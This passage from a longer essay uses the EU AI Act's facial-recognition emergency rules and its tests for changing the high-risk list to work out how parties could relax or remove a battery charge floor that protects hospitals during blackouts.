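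The EU's AI Act includes a strict version for police use of live facial recognition in public places, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Police normally need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority before each use. In an urgent case they can start without it, but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results.

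The parties could adopt a similar rule for a 30% floor. During a blackout, the operator could run the batteries down to 20% to supply hospitals, and would have to report this to the other parties within 24 hours. The 30% floor would apply again after the blackout.

This case differs from facial recognition in two ways. The police can delete data, but the operator cannot take back electricity that the hospitals have used. Restoring the 30% floor as soon as the mains supply returns would also put the controller in breach if the batteries were at 28%. The rule must allow time for recharging, and the controller must use the batteries only for hospital supply until they are back above 30%.

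A later review can discourage the operator from declaring a false emergency, but it also comes too late to stop the misuse, since even the longest blackout would be over before the 24-hour deadline. The parties could define an emergency by something that meters record, such as the loss of mains supply to a hospital, so that nobody has to judge whether one exists.

Repeated emergencies can turn a temporary relaxation into a permanent one. If the operator used the exception in 40 blackouts a year, the ordinary floor would no longer describe how the batteries run. A yearly limit on hours under the exception would expose this, but ending the exception at the limit might cut off a hospital in the last blackout of a bad year. Reaching the limit should instead trigger a full review of the floor, with the exception left in force until the review is complete.

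### Published tests for removal

When parties adopt a restriction, they can also publish the conditions for removing it. The AI Act does this for its list of high-risk uses of AI, such as selecting job applicants. Developers of systems for the listed uses must meet requirements on risk management and data quality, among other things. Article 7 lets the European Commission change the list, but sets different tests for adding and removing a use.

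| | Adding a use | Removing a use |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | At least as great as the risk from uses already on the list | No longer significant for health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Other condition | The use falls within an area that the list already covers | Removal does not decrease the overall level of protection under EU law |
| Who can block the change | The European Parliament or the Council | The European Parliament or the Council |

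Article 7(3) sets two conditions for removal, and both must hold. The European Union left Article 7 unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026. However, it postponed the article's start date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* shows, so the removal test is law but does not yet apply.

The test for removing a use from the list gives the Commission a standard to apply and companies something to prove. When judging risk, the Commission must consider criteria that include a system's benefits and how easily people can correct or reverse its results. But the test works less well for uses that never belonged on the list than for uses that have become safer, because a system can't "no longer" pose a risk it never posed. The Commission is also "empowered" but not required to remove a use, so it may leave one on the list even when both conditions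 hold.

A neighbouring provision, Article 6, treats loosening and tightening differently. It exempts some systems from the high-risk rules, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's copy, the Commission may add an exemption if there is concrete and reliable evidence that the systems concerned pose no significant risk, but it *must* delete one if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection.

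These tests bind the Commission but not the legislators who wrote them. The July 2026 amendments delayed the obligations for listed uses by 16 months because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Parliament and the Council made this change through ordinary legislation, so Article 7(3) did not apply. The same law banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, so, like the American pesticide law, it combined a relaxation with new restrictions. Published tests can guide routine corrections, but parties with the power to rewrite the agreement can always bypass them.

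The parties could adapt both conditions to the charge floor. They would lower a 30% floor if tests found no damage to the batteries at the lower charge, and if the hospitals' overall protection did not fall. The second condition helps with repairs because it applies to the whole specification. Lowering the floor to 20% loosens R1 but gives the hospitals another 10 MWh in a blackout, so their protection improves.

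The parties should also decide what happens when a proposal passes. The whaling commission set a date for its review but did not specify what would follow. Here, the floor could fall 60 days after the verifier confirms both conditions, unless an independent panel finds an error in the evidence. The trust could challenge the test results but no longer block the change by withholding its vote.

People who write a test for removing a restriction base it on the reasons they know for having the restriction. If the trust wanted a 30% floor because blackouts were common, it might have proposed lowering the floor only when blackouts became rarer. That test would keep the floor at 30% while blackouts were common, which is when the floor was most dangerous. The parties therefore need another ground for removal that any of them could invoke: proof from the verifier that the restriction conflicts with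 another rule.
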